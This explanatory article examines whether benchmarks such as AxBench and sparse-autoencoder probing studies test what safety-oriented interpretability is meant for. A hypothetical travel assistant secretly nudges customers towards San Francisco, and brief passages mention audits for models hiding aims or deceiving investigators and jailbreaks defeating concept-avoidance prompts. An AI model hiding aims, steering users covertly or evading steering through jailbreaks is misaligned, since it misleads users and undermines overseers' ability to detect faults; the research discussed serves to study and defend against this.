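# Whether downstream-task benchmarks measure what safety interpretability is for

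## What interpretability methods do and what they are asked to prove

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. In much of the recent work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, researchers read the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer and try to work out what those numbers stand for. This branch is usually called mechanistic interpretability. It exists because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Engineers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets billions of numerical weights. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant.

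Researchers disagree about how to tell whether interpretability methods work. Many think a new method should beat simpler techniques on a task people already care about. Others, usually with AI safety in mind, reply that the tasks in use don't test what they want the methods for.

### Finding the Golden Gate Bridge inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs an activation for every token, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation pointing further along the "bridge" direction has more to do with bridges. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford and the Pr(AI)²R Group, calls this assumption by its usual name, the linear representation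 hypothesis.

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model is dealing with the Golden Gate Bridge, the example Wu and colleagues use to explain their benchmark. She collects 72 passages that mention the bridge and 72 that do not (the numbers in their main experiments), runs the model on all of them and records the activations. The simplest next step is to average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. If each activation had only two numbers, and the bridge passages averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). Scaling this to length one gives the difference-in-means vector, (1, 0). To score a new activation, she multiplies it by the vector entry by entry and adds up the products. An activation of (2.8, 0.4) scores 2.8 and probably concerns the bridge, while (0.9, 1.5) scores 0.9 and probably doesn't. A passage gets the score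 of its highest-scoring token.

A linear probe also scores activations along one direction, but training finds that direction by trial and correction. The training procedure turns each score into a probability, compares it with the true label, and adjusts the direction until the penalty for wrong or overconfident guesses stops falling. With either method, if most of the bridge passages also mention fog, the direction will partly represent fog. Both methods also need someone who already has the concept in mind and can gather examples of it.

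Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reverse this order. Single neurons in a language model mostly respond to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts without any labels, by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. In the standard design, it takes an activation h and computes a list of strengths, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. It then builds a reconstruction, ĥ = Df + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training lowers ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first.

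Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which Anthropic's researchers call a "feature". Another language model then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a short description as its label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Amodei reports that his company found over 30 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

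Directions can also be used for steering, in which the researcher changes the activations while the model is writing, most simply by adding a multiple of a direction, so that h becomes h + αw. With α = 4, the activation (0.9, 1.5) from the example becomes (4.9, 1.5), and the later layers process the text as if it were about the bridge. Anthropic did something of this kind in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with the bridge latent turned up, which mentioned the bridge in conversations about any topic. Steering tests more than detection does, because a direction may correlate with a concept without influencing what the model writes.

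Circuits are chains of features. According to Amodei, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A researcher can test a claim like this by intervening on the middle step, for example by suppressing "Texas" or patching in the activation from a question about another state, and checking whether the answer changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

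### The ordinary ways of doing the same jobs

Prompting can also get a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. This means putting a sentence of instructions before the user's question, which requires no access to activations or weights. Prompting can be used for detection too, by asking a language model whether a passage mentions the bridge.

In fine-tuning, the developer collects responses that mention the bridge and trains the model further on them, adjusting its weights until such responses become likely. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 4 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 (B has four columns and A four rows) adjusts 16,000.

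Baselines are the standard methods that a new method is compared against on the same task. A linear probe reads activations, so it belongs to interpretability, but researchers mostly treat it as a baseline because it is old, easy to train and needs little compute.

### Why researchers began to ask for baselines

An explanation of a neural network can be appealing but wrong, and for years the field had no agreed way to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, since explanations are for people and people had at least found them reasonable. But intuition cannot show which of two methods is better, or whether a method that helps with one task will help with another.

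Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. To test a method meant to help doctors diagnose, for example, evaluators have doctors diagnose with it and compare their results with those they achieve when another person explains the case. Human-grounded evaluations also use people but simplify the task, for example by showing someone an explanation and an input and asking what the model will output. Functionally grounded evaluations involve no people and compute a proxy, such as the number of terms in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted proxies used mainly for kinds of model that human experiments had already shown to be interpretable. They also wrote that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution," a rule that both sides of the present dispute could accept.

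*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still criticizes the field for treating hypotheses as conclusions, and calls for comparisons with competitive baselines. Stephen Casper of MIT, one of its co-authors, had been making the same criticisms since 2023 in a series of essays written from an engineer's point of view. He looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, that had "interpretability" in its title. He found four, and in his judgement none tied its method to anything of practical value.

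Casper's standard is easiest to see in his example of a neuron in an image classifier. A visualisation of the neuron looks like dogs. That is a hypothesis. The neuron then responds more to pictures of dogs than to other pictures, which helps, though it could still be doing something more complicated. He is satisfied only when somebody deletes the neuron and the network can no longer recognise dogs, including dogs in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while it handles everything else as before. In 2024 he put the same thought into five tiers of rigour:

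1. Pontification: the researcher looks at a result and announces what it means.
2. Basic science: the interpretation yields a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: the method does a useful kind of job, but on a small or hand-picked case.
4. Useful engineering: the method does a useful job that other techniques cannot do, or cannot do better.
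5. Net safety benefit: the method also reduces risk by more than it helps anyone build more powerful systems.

He placed Golden Gate Claude on the third tier. He thought the field had barely reached the fourth, through a study that extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, and he left the fifth empty. A benchmark that compares a method with baselines tests for the fourth tier at most. Even the best-known advocate of such benchmarks did not treat beating the baselines as proof that a method contributes to safety.

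The demand became urgent with SAEs, which had taken up a great deal of the field's effort. Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so developers could not check SAEs against it. They tracked proxies instead, mainly how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active latents. Such a proxy can mislead badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with planted concepts. Three of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that on real models, too, better proxy scores do not reliably lead to better practical results.

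Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs are ever going to serve ambitious ends, they should already make something new possible. They chose the detection of harmful requests, and ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a similar experience across a range of probing tasks. They had wanted SAEs to win, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they describe being "initially tricked" by good results that disappeared each time they looked harder for a strong baseline. On steering, Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every other method and that SAEs were uncompetitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering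 LLMs?*, have since brought SAEs close to LoRA on the same benchmark by using labelled data to choose and name the latents.

### What the safety side wants the methods for

The reply from safety researchers starts from a point that Doshi-Velez and Kim had already made. They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system, and that when they can, they may as well measure it. Safety was one of their examples, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A benchmark task, however, has to be written down. Safety researchers have at least three uses for interpretability in mind that are hard to turn into benchmark tasks, and these should be kept separate because success means something different in each.

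One use of interpretability is to discover mechanisms that nobody anticipated. A researcher who suspects that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge unusually often can train a probe for it in an afternoon. If she hasn't thought of it, she won't have examples to train the probe on. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a basic limit of probes, which find only what researchers look for. An SAE at least gives her a list of features to read through. A method can be wrong quite often and still be useful for this purpose, because a false lead wastes only a few hours and she can confirm a real one with any tool, including a probe.

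Worst-case assurance is a much stricter aim, because it requires justified confidence that a model will not fail badly on any input, tested or untested. Amodei's example is the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. Developers now learn that a jailbreak exists only when somebody happens to find it, and he hopes that seeing inside the model would let them block the whole class and set limits on how wrong a model can go. Sharkey and colleagues discuss the strong form of this assurance, an argument that a model contains no mechanism for some behaviour. An average score is weak evidence for such assurance, since a method that catches 95 of 100 known flaws might top a leaderboard and still give its user no assurance about the other five. One task result does bear on assurance, and it is unfavourable. Smith and colleagues found that probes did worse on unfamiliar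 data when they used an SAE's reconstruction than when they used the original activations. If the SAE discards information about harmful intent, an all-clear based on its latents does not cover what was discarded.

An alignment audit investigates whether a particular model has hidden aims. It is distinctive because the model may be working against the investigator. Amodei compares asking a model about its goals to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He would like audits to become a kind of brain scan that detects deception, power-seeking and other faults before release, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. An audit ends in a verdict on one model, so the natural measure of a tool is whether investigators who have it reach the right verdict more often than those who don't.

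### How a good benchmark can miss the point

In a well-built test of the bridge example, the labels are correct, the test passages are new, and every method gets the same data and a fair amount of tuning. If prompting beats SAEs at making the model talk about the bridge in such a test, a developer who wants a model to talk about bridges should use a prompt, regardless of any argument about AI safety.

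Suppose a company's travel assistant has developed a habit of nudging customers towards San Francisco, and nobody suspects it. Nobody can write a prompt or train a probe for the habit, because nobody knows what to look for. An investigator who looks through the latents active on questions about holidays in Norway might notice one labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". The benchmark score is still accurate, but it measures how well each method handles a concept the experimenter supplied, and in the travel case the difficulty is finding the concept.

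This defence has a limit. To notice the bridge latent, the investigator needs an SAE that has such a latent, with a roughly correct label, and that latent must be active when the model is representing the bridge. Detection benchmarks measure similar abilities. If an SAE cannot pick out harmful intent when everyone knows it is there, there is little reason to expect it to do better with something unknown. Smith and colleagues took their result as evidence of this sort, but cautioned that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as designed while the probe combines many concepts. Poor scores on named concepts should therefore lower expectations for unnamed ones, by an amount that depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Even where the defence holds, it answers an objection but provides no evidence that the methods work. By Doshi-Velez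 and Kim's rule, anyone who claims that a method finds hidden objectives should present a test in which it finds some.

### Who is on which side

Most of the people involved don't fit neatly into a split between university researchers who want benchmarks and AI companies that want to be left alone to explore. Some examples do fit. AxBench came largely from Stanford, and Amodei, who makes the most ambitious claims for interpretability as a safety tool, runs an AI company.

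Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team and has spent years arguing that interpretability matters for safety. He co-wrote SAEBench, the team's negative report and the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Samuel Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also co-wrote SAEBench. Several results that sceptics cite therefore come from people who had hoped for the opposite. The bluntest attack also came from within the safety community. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially catching deceptive models, the use its supporters care about most.

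In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor and co-author of AxBench, sees no safety success story for interpretability so far. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as is publicly known, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and prompts, without analysing the model's circuits. Yet he says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise.

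Smith and colleagues reached a similar position from the opposite direction. They put less effort into basic SAE research and said they thought the field had put too much into it, but they kept SAEs for exploratory debugging of strange behaviour. SAEs had helped with this even in the project whose results counted against them. Their latents revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have learned instead of harm.

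## AxBench, a test of steering and concept detection

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 because no benchmark then allowed a direct comparison of proposed methods for steering language models. Prompting beat every other steering method on it, and SAEs were not competitive. Much of the argument about SAE steering has since used AxBench. Defenders of SAEs mostly accept its scoring rules but dispute how Wu and colleagues picked the latents.

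### How the test works

The benchmark uses two layers from each of two Google open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2 and 9 billion weights). Each of these four settings has its own list of 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma models, so every concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, and this choice of concepts favors SAEs only if those labels are right.

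Each concept has 144 synthetic training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples are hard negatives, which share vocabulary with the concept but use it in another sense. For a concept about bridges, a hard negative might mention a dental bridge.

In the detection half of the benchmark, each method scores the test passages and is evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

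In the steering half, the model must follow an ordinary instruction from a public collection while including the concept in its response. Each concept has five instructions for choosing how strongly to steer and five others for scoring the result. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes the prompt.

A judge, another language model, then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any rating is 0. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

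In one example from their own runs, Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then added a warning to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5. In another, they amplified a "China" latent, and the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That response got full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

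Because the ratings are whole numbers, a response scores either 0 or at least 1 (three ratings of 1 give 1). SAEs averaged 0.165, which means at least 83 per cent of the responses they steered scored 0.

### The scores

The first column of the table gives the average steering scores that Wu and colleagues report. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints the separate scores for the 9B model, and the scores for the 2B model can be calculated from these and the averages.

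| Steering method | All four settings | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting's lead comes from its results on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it tied with LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that keeps the weights fixed and learns to shift the activations of the prompt's tokens along a few directions. Prompting's score rose by half from the 2B to the 9B model, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions. No other method's score changed by more than about 0.06.

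Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. That training helps explain the result but doesn't weaken it for anyone choosing a tool, because a developer who wants a chat model to mention bridges can use the training too.

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns one direction w for each concept and uses it both to detect and to steer. To detect, it gives each token the score a = ReLU(h·w), where h is the token's activation. To steer during training, it averages the k highest token scores in a passage and adds that multiple of w to the activations. Suppose three tokens score 2.8, 2.0 and 0.1, and k is 2. The average of the top two is 2.4, so every activation h becomes h + 2.4w. Training then adjusts w to lower

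−Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, steered activations) + λ Σ aᵢ,

where the first sum runs over the tokens of the example response and the second over the tokens outside the top k. The first term rewards a direction that makes the example responses likely. The second penalises stray scores, such as the 0.1, and keeps the direction selective.

Difference-in-means has no equivalent of the first term. It only compares passages, without measuring the effect of adding the difference back in. This may be why it did so well at detection, with an AUROC of 0.942, and so badly at steering. On detection, linear probes reached 0.940, prompting 0.929, and SAEs 0.695.

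Wu and colleagues also compared the methods with SAEs on steering, concept by concept. In their table, ReFT-r1 beat the SAE 81.8 per cent of the time and difference-in-means 58.7 per cent (the running text gives 88.0 and 61.6). Difference-in-means was therefore only modestly better at steering than an SAE, although it learned from labelled examples of every concept.

### Good detectors can be poor levers

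A latent can fail this test because it is useless or because its label is wrong. To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose, for each concept, the latent that best distinguished training passages with the concept from those without it. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below that of a linear probe. So for most concepts, the dictionary contains a latent that tracks the concept fairly well, but it is often not the one labeled with that concept.

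Steering did not improve. It went from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model is reading, from output features, which affect what it writes. To tell them apart, they pass a latent's direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), turn up the latent and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, the output score is (1 − r/V)p, minus the same quantity without steering.

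One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up high made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents rarely score high on both. In a random sample of 6,800, input scores were high mostly in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. Anyone who picks latents by how well they detect a concept will therefore tend to pick input features.

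When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The filter explains only part of this difference. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered runs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so at the later layer about three-quarters of the improvement came from something else in their set-up.

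Filtering also makes the test easier for SAEs, because dropping a latent also drops its concept. The SAE average then covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for prompting and LoRA still cover the full list. A developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't drop it just because the SAE handles it badly. Arad and colleagues say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7 per cent of the best method's performance at the earlier layer, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 (0.630), LoReFT (0.777) and prompting (1.075) all scored higher at that layer.

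The output score preserves the main attraction of SAEs, because computing it takes one run of the model and no labelled examples. But it detects only effects that appear as particular words. If a latent made a model more evasive without favouring any of the 20 tokens listed for that latent, it would get a low score and the filter would remove it.

### Relabelling the latents

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels altogether. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post by topic, and looked for latents that predict the tags. They counted a latent as predicting a tag such as "baseball" for a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each latent-tag pair by how many of the predicted posts had the tag and how many of the tagged posts the latent caught, correcting for how common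 the tag was. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied a mild version of Arad and colleagues' output filter, and kept the 50 best pairs.

On Gemma-2-9B, tags from several forums brought SAE steering roughly level with AxBench's LoRA scores of 0.602 and 0.580. Jørgensen and Hansen report their scores only in plots, so the comparison can't be much more exact.

Their title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", which claims more than the results show. Prompting is the simplest baseline in AxBench, and it still beat the SAEs, as they acknowledge in the paper. The SAEs came close to LoRA without clearly passing it. They scored much higher than difference-in-means did in the old AxBench results, so the title is defensible if the reader takes that as the baseline.

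Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, where the concepts were the original latent labels, and did not train a LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original labels, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand, and LoRA might have improved too. Their SAEs also had a choice of concepts, because their procedure searches many tags and latents for the pairs that fit best, whereas AxBench tests whether an SAE can steer towards a given concept.

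Easier concepts don't explain the whole gain, though. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original labels, the latents their procedure had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones. This was true even without the output filter, which made only a modest difference in their experiments. The filter's modest effect fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' account, in which output scores are what separate good steering latents from bad ones.

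It is unclear how much finer tuning contributed to Jørgensen and Hansen's good result. They tuned the steering strength separately for each pair and describe AxBench as having used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe their procedure differently. The type of intervention does not obviously explain the result either. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped each latent, which means holding its activation at a fixed value, but when Wu and colleagues tried clamping, their SAE score fell to 0.088. The method also did not steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B well, so the good result is so far limited to one model and its SAEs.

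The judge may be scoring every method a little too low. With a "cavalry" latent turned up, the model rewrote an ambiguous sentence about a chicken to begin with a horse, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish students rate responses, and the students gave higher scores on some criteria. But there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

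### What is left of the unsupervised advantage

Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure requires at least 50 tagged posts for every concept it names, although the case for SAEs was that nobody needs to collect examples of a concept first. By comparison, AxBench gives its supervised methods 72 positive examples. Someone with 50 posts about baseball could compute a difference-in-means vector or train a LoRA on them. Until somebody tests these methods on the same posts and tags, there is no good evidence that an SAE makes better use of the labels.

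The SAE still has some advantage, because it learns its directions without labels and the tags only name them afterwards. Forum users had already written the tags for their own reasons, so naming the directions took little extra work. A catalogue of reliable names could be useful to many people who never see the posts, but it would contain only topics that somebody had thought to tag.

Other work on choosing latents has also relied on labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. SAEs often split one concept among several latents, and latents that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding them to the selection. But training the probe requires labelled examples, and the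 probe's direction could itself be used for steering.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found latents by comparing prompts that contain an instruction with the same prompts without it. The tests were not part of AxBench, and some had a definite right answer, such as replying in JSON, a standard data format. When the prompt had no instruction to use JSON, steering with a difference-in-means vector produced it 97.56 per cent of the time. The best single latent produced it 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.07 per cent for adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. Another latent whose label mentioned JSON never worked.

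Results were better for writing in lower case, where two latents reached 91 and 92 per cent, close to the difference vector's 95.56 per cent and above the 80 per cent from a plain instruction. So steering can beat a prompt on some tasks. However, neither latent's label had any obvious connection to lower case, so nobody would have chosen them by reading the labels. Xie also reports that SAEs beat difference-in-means on mathematics problems, with a steering strength that fades as the model writes.

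### Larger models and hostile users

A few months later, four of the AxBench researchers worked on a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It added Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, using 100 concepts from one of the 9B lists to save computing. The team suspected that activation-based methods had done badly because they were trained to imitate responses that contain the concept.

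Their alternative, RePS, learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training pushes the model to be more likely to produce the response with the concept when the steering direction is added, and the other response when the direction is removed. Removal replaces the activation h with h − ReLU(h·w)w/‖w‖², which subtracts the component of h along the steering direction w if that component is positive and otherwise leaves h unchanged. With the bridge direction w = (1, 0), for example, the activation (2.8, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4).

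RePS did better than imitation at all four model sizes. It substantially narrowed the gap to prompting but did not close it, so prompting's lead is not limited to small models. RePS improves steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT, which all learn from labelled examples, but it does not directly improve SAEs.

The same experiments include a task closer to safety work, in which the model has to keep a concept out of its answers. Jailbreaks often got past a prompt that told the model to avoid the concept, but interventions trained with RePS held up. A user can override a system prompt by adding more text. The main AxBench ranking doesn't measure this weakness, because its ordinary instructions come from users who aren't trying to defeat the steering, so prompting's first place may not carry over to users who are.

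### When nobody supplies the concept

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept labels are shallow and that the supervised methods work only for concepts known in advance. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees", and getting a model to use such terms is very different from finding out whether it is pursuing an aim of its own.

AxBench also requires a specified concept at every stage. The training examples illustrate it, the prompt names it, and the judge needs it to give a rating. The ranking therefore doesn't show which method would work best for an investigator like the one in the travel-assistant example, who has no concept to supply.

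Some of the individual scores still matter to her. If she explores a model by reading latent labels, she needs them to be accurate. The detection score of 0.695 measures fairly directly how far she can trust them, and it is discouraging. The score of 0.917 is more encouraging about what the dictionary contains, but getting it took labelled examples of each concept, which she doesn't have.

She would also want something different from steering. The guide to Beijing scored 0, and a developer would agree with that score, since the user had asked about Alabama. But an investigator trying to work out what the latent does would learn from the same response that the latent has to do with China. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend steering for this purpose. They call it "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products, but value it as a check on whether a label describes what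 a latent causes. Only the concept rating matters for this check, and on that rating the latents they had selected with the help of tags nearly matched prompting. SAEs remained well behind with randomly drawn latents and their existing labels, which are closer to what an investigator would start with.

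## Sparse autoencoders against plain probes as classifiers

AxBench gave its probes 144 clean, balanced training examples for each concept, enough that supervised methods should do well. Supporters of SAEs had more reason to expect them to beat probes when labels are scarce, imbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data. Two teams tested such conditions in early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team used one task clearly relevant to safety, detecting harmful requests.

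### Why a dictionary might rescue a weak dataset

A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, one for each entry of the activation. With 20 labelled passages, many settings of those weights classify all 20 correctly, and most of them rely on coincidences in those passages. If an SAE's latents represent separate concepts, a probe limited to 16 of them can fit fewer coincidences. The same reasoning applies when only 5 per cent of the examples are positive, or when a third are mislabelled. If the test passages come from a new source, a probe that uses a "mentions a bridge" latent should still work, while one that relies on a mixture of fog, tourism and punctuation might not.

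Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do worse than plain probes under ordinary conditions, because the latents preserve less information than the activations. They hoped that in hard conditions the advantage of starting from latents would outweigh this loss of information.

The restriction to 16 latents is weaker than it sounds. The team chose them from dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, picking those whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples. With ten labelled passages, some irrelevant latents will probably separate the two groups by chance.

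### An extra arrow in the quiver

The 113 datasets cover questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. Kantamneni and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of their probes used the last token's activation at one layer.

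The five baselines were logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the labels of similar training examples, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on either 16 or 128 latents.

To measure what SAEs would add in practice, the team imagined a practitioner choosing among several methods. She trains all five baselines on a dataset, picks the one with the best validation AUROC, and scores it on held-out test data. She then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the baselines. The difference between the two test scores is the SAEs' contribution.

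With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The team then cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement at any of these settings.

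SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons that did not use the quiver. Those comparisons avoid a possible unfairness to SAEs in the quiver, where each additional method is another chance to pick one that only looked good on the validation set. When data were very scarce, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke such ties in favour of the SAE.

Sparse autoencoder probes also did worse than plain probes when the test data came from a different distribution. Eight datasets had altered versions, some with the text in another language and others with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC above 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Its label mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not specify English.

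The team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Early wins that a better baseline removed

At first, SAEs seemed to beat plain probes on some very noisy datasets. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, this was because the team compared the best test scores for each method, which a practitioner can't see in advance. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell where the SAE would be better.

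Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes could slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting text related to biological weapons. Their SAE probe took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage, so it could use evidence from every token. To make the comparison fair, they also took the maximum of each entry in the raw activations across tokens. This is a poor baseline, because a concept usually corresponds to a direction that spans many entries, and taking each entry's maximum separately mixes values from different tokens.

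Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, q and v, and scores a passage as

Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q).

Here xₜ is the activation of token t. The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines the token's contribution. If three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and contributions of 0, 3 and 1, the passage scores 2.5.

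SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. On a random sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used the whole passage beat baselines that still used one token on 19.6 per cent. When the baselines could also use attention pooling, this fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

Gallifant and colleagues also reported that SAE probes outperformed baselines on safety-related datasets, again using baselines that read a single token. They simplified each latent to on or off, which made the SAE probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

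### Finding faults in the data

The most promising results for SAEs were in finding problems with the datasets themselves. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and where it disagreed with the labels, the labels were often wrong. For instance, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected 25 per cent of the labels. That figure may be too high, since human judges in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13 per cent.

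A second dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier trained on this data to detect ChatGPT's writing might therefore have learned to detect final punctuation instead.

The team first thought that only SAEs could expose these faults. Then Nanda suggested running the plain probe over a large body of unrelated text to see which tokens it scored highest. For the ChatGPT dataset, these were mostly punctuation marks. On CoLA, the plain probe also flagged the tobacco sentence.

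The SAE kept some advantage on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, where the single latent did considerably better than the plain probe, which had learned from those labels. But the two had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

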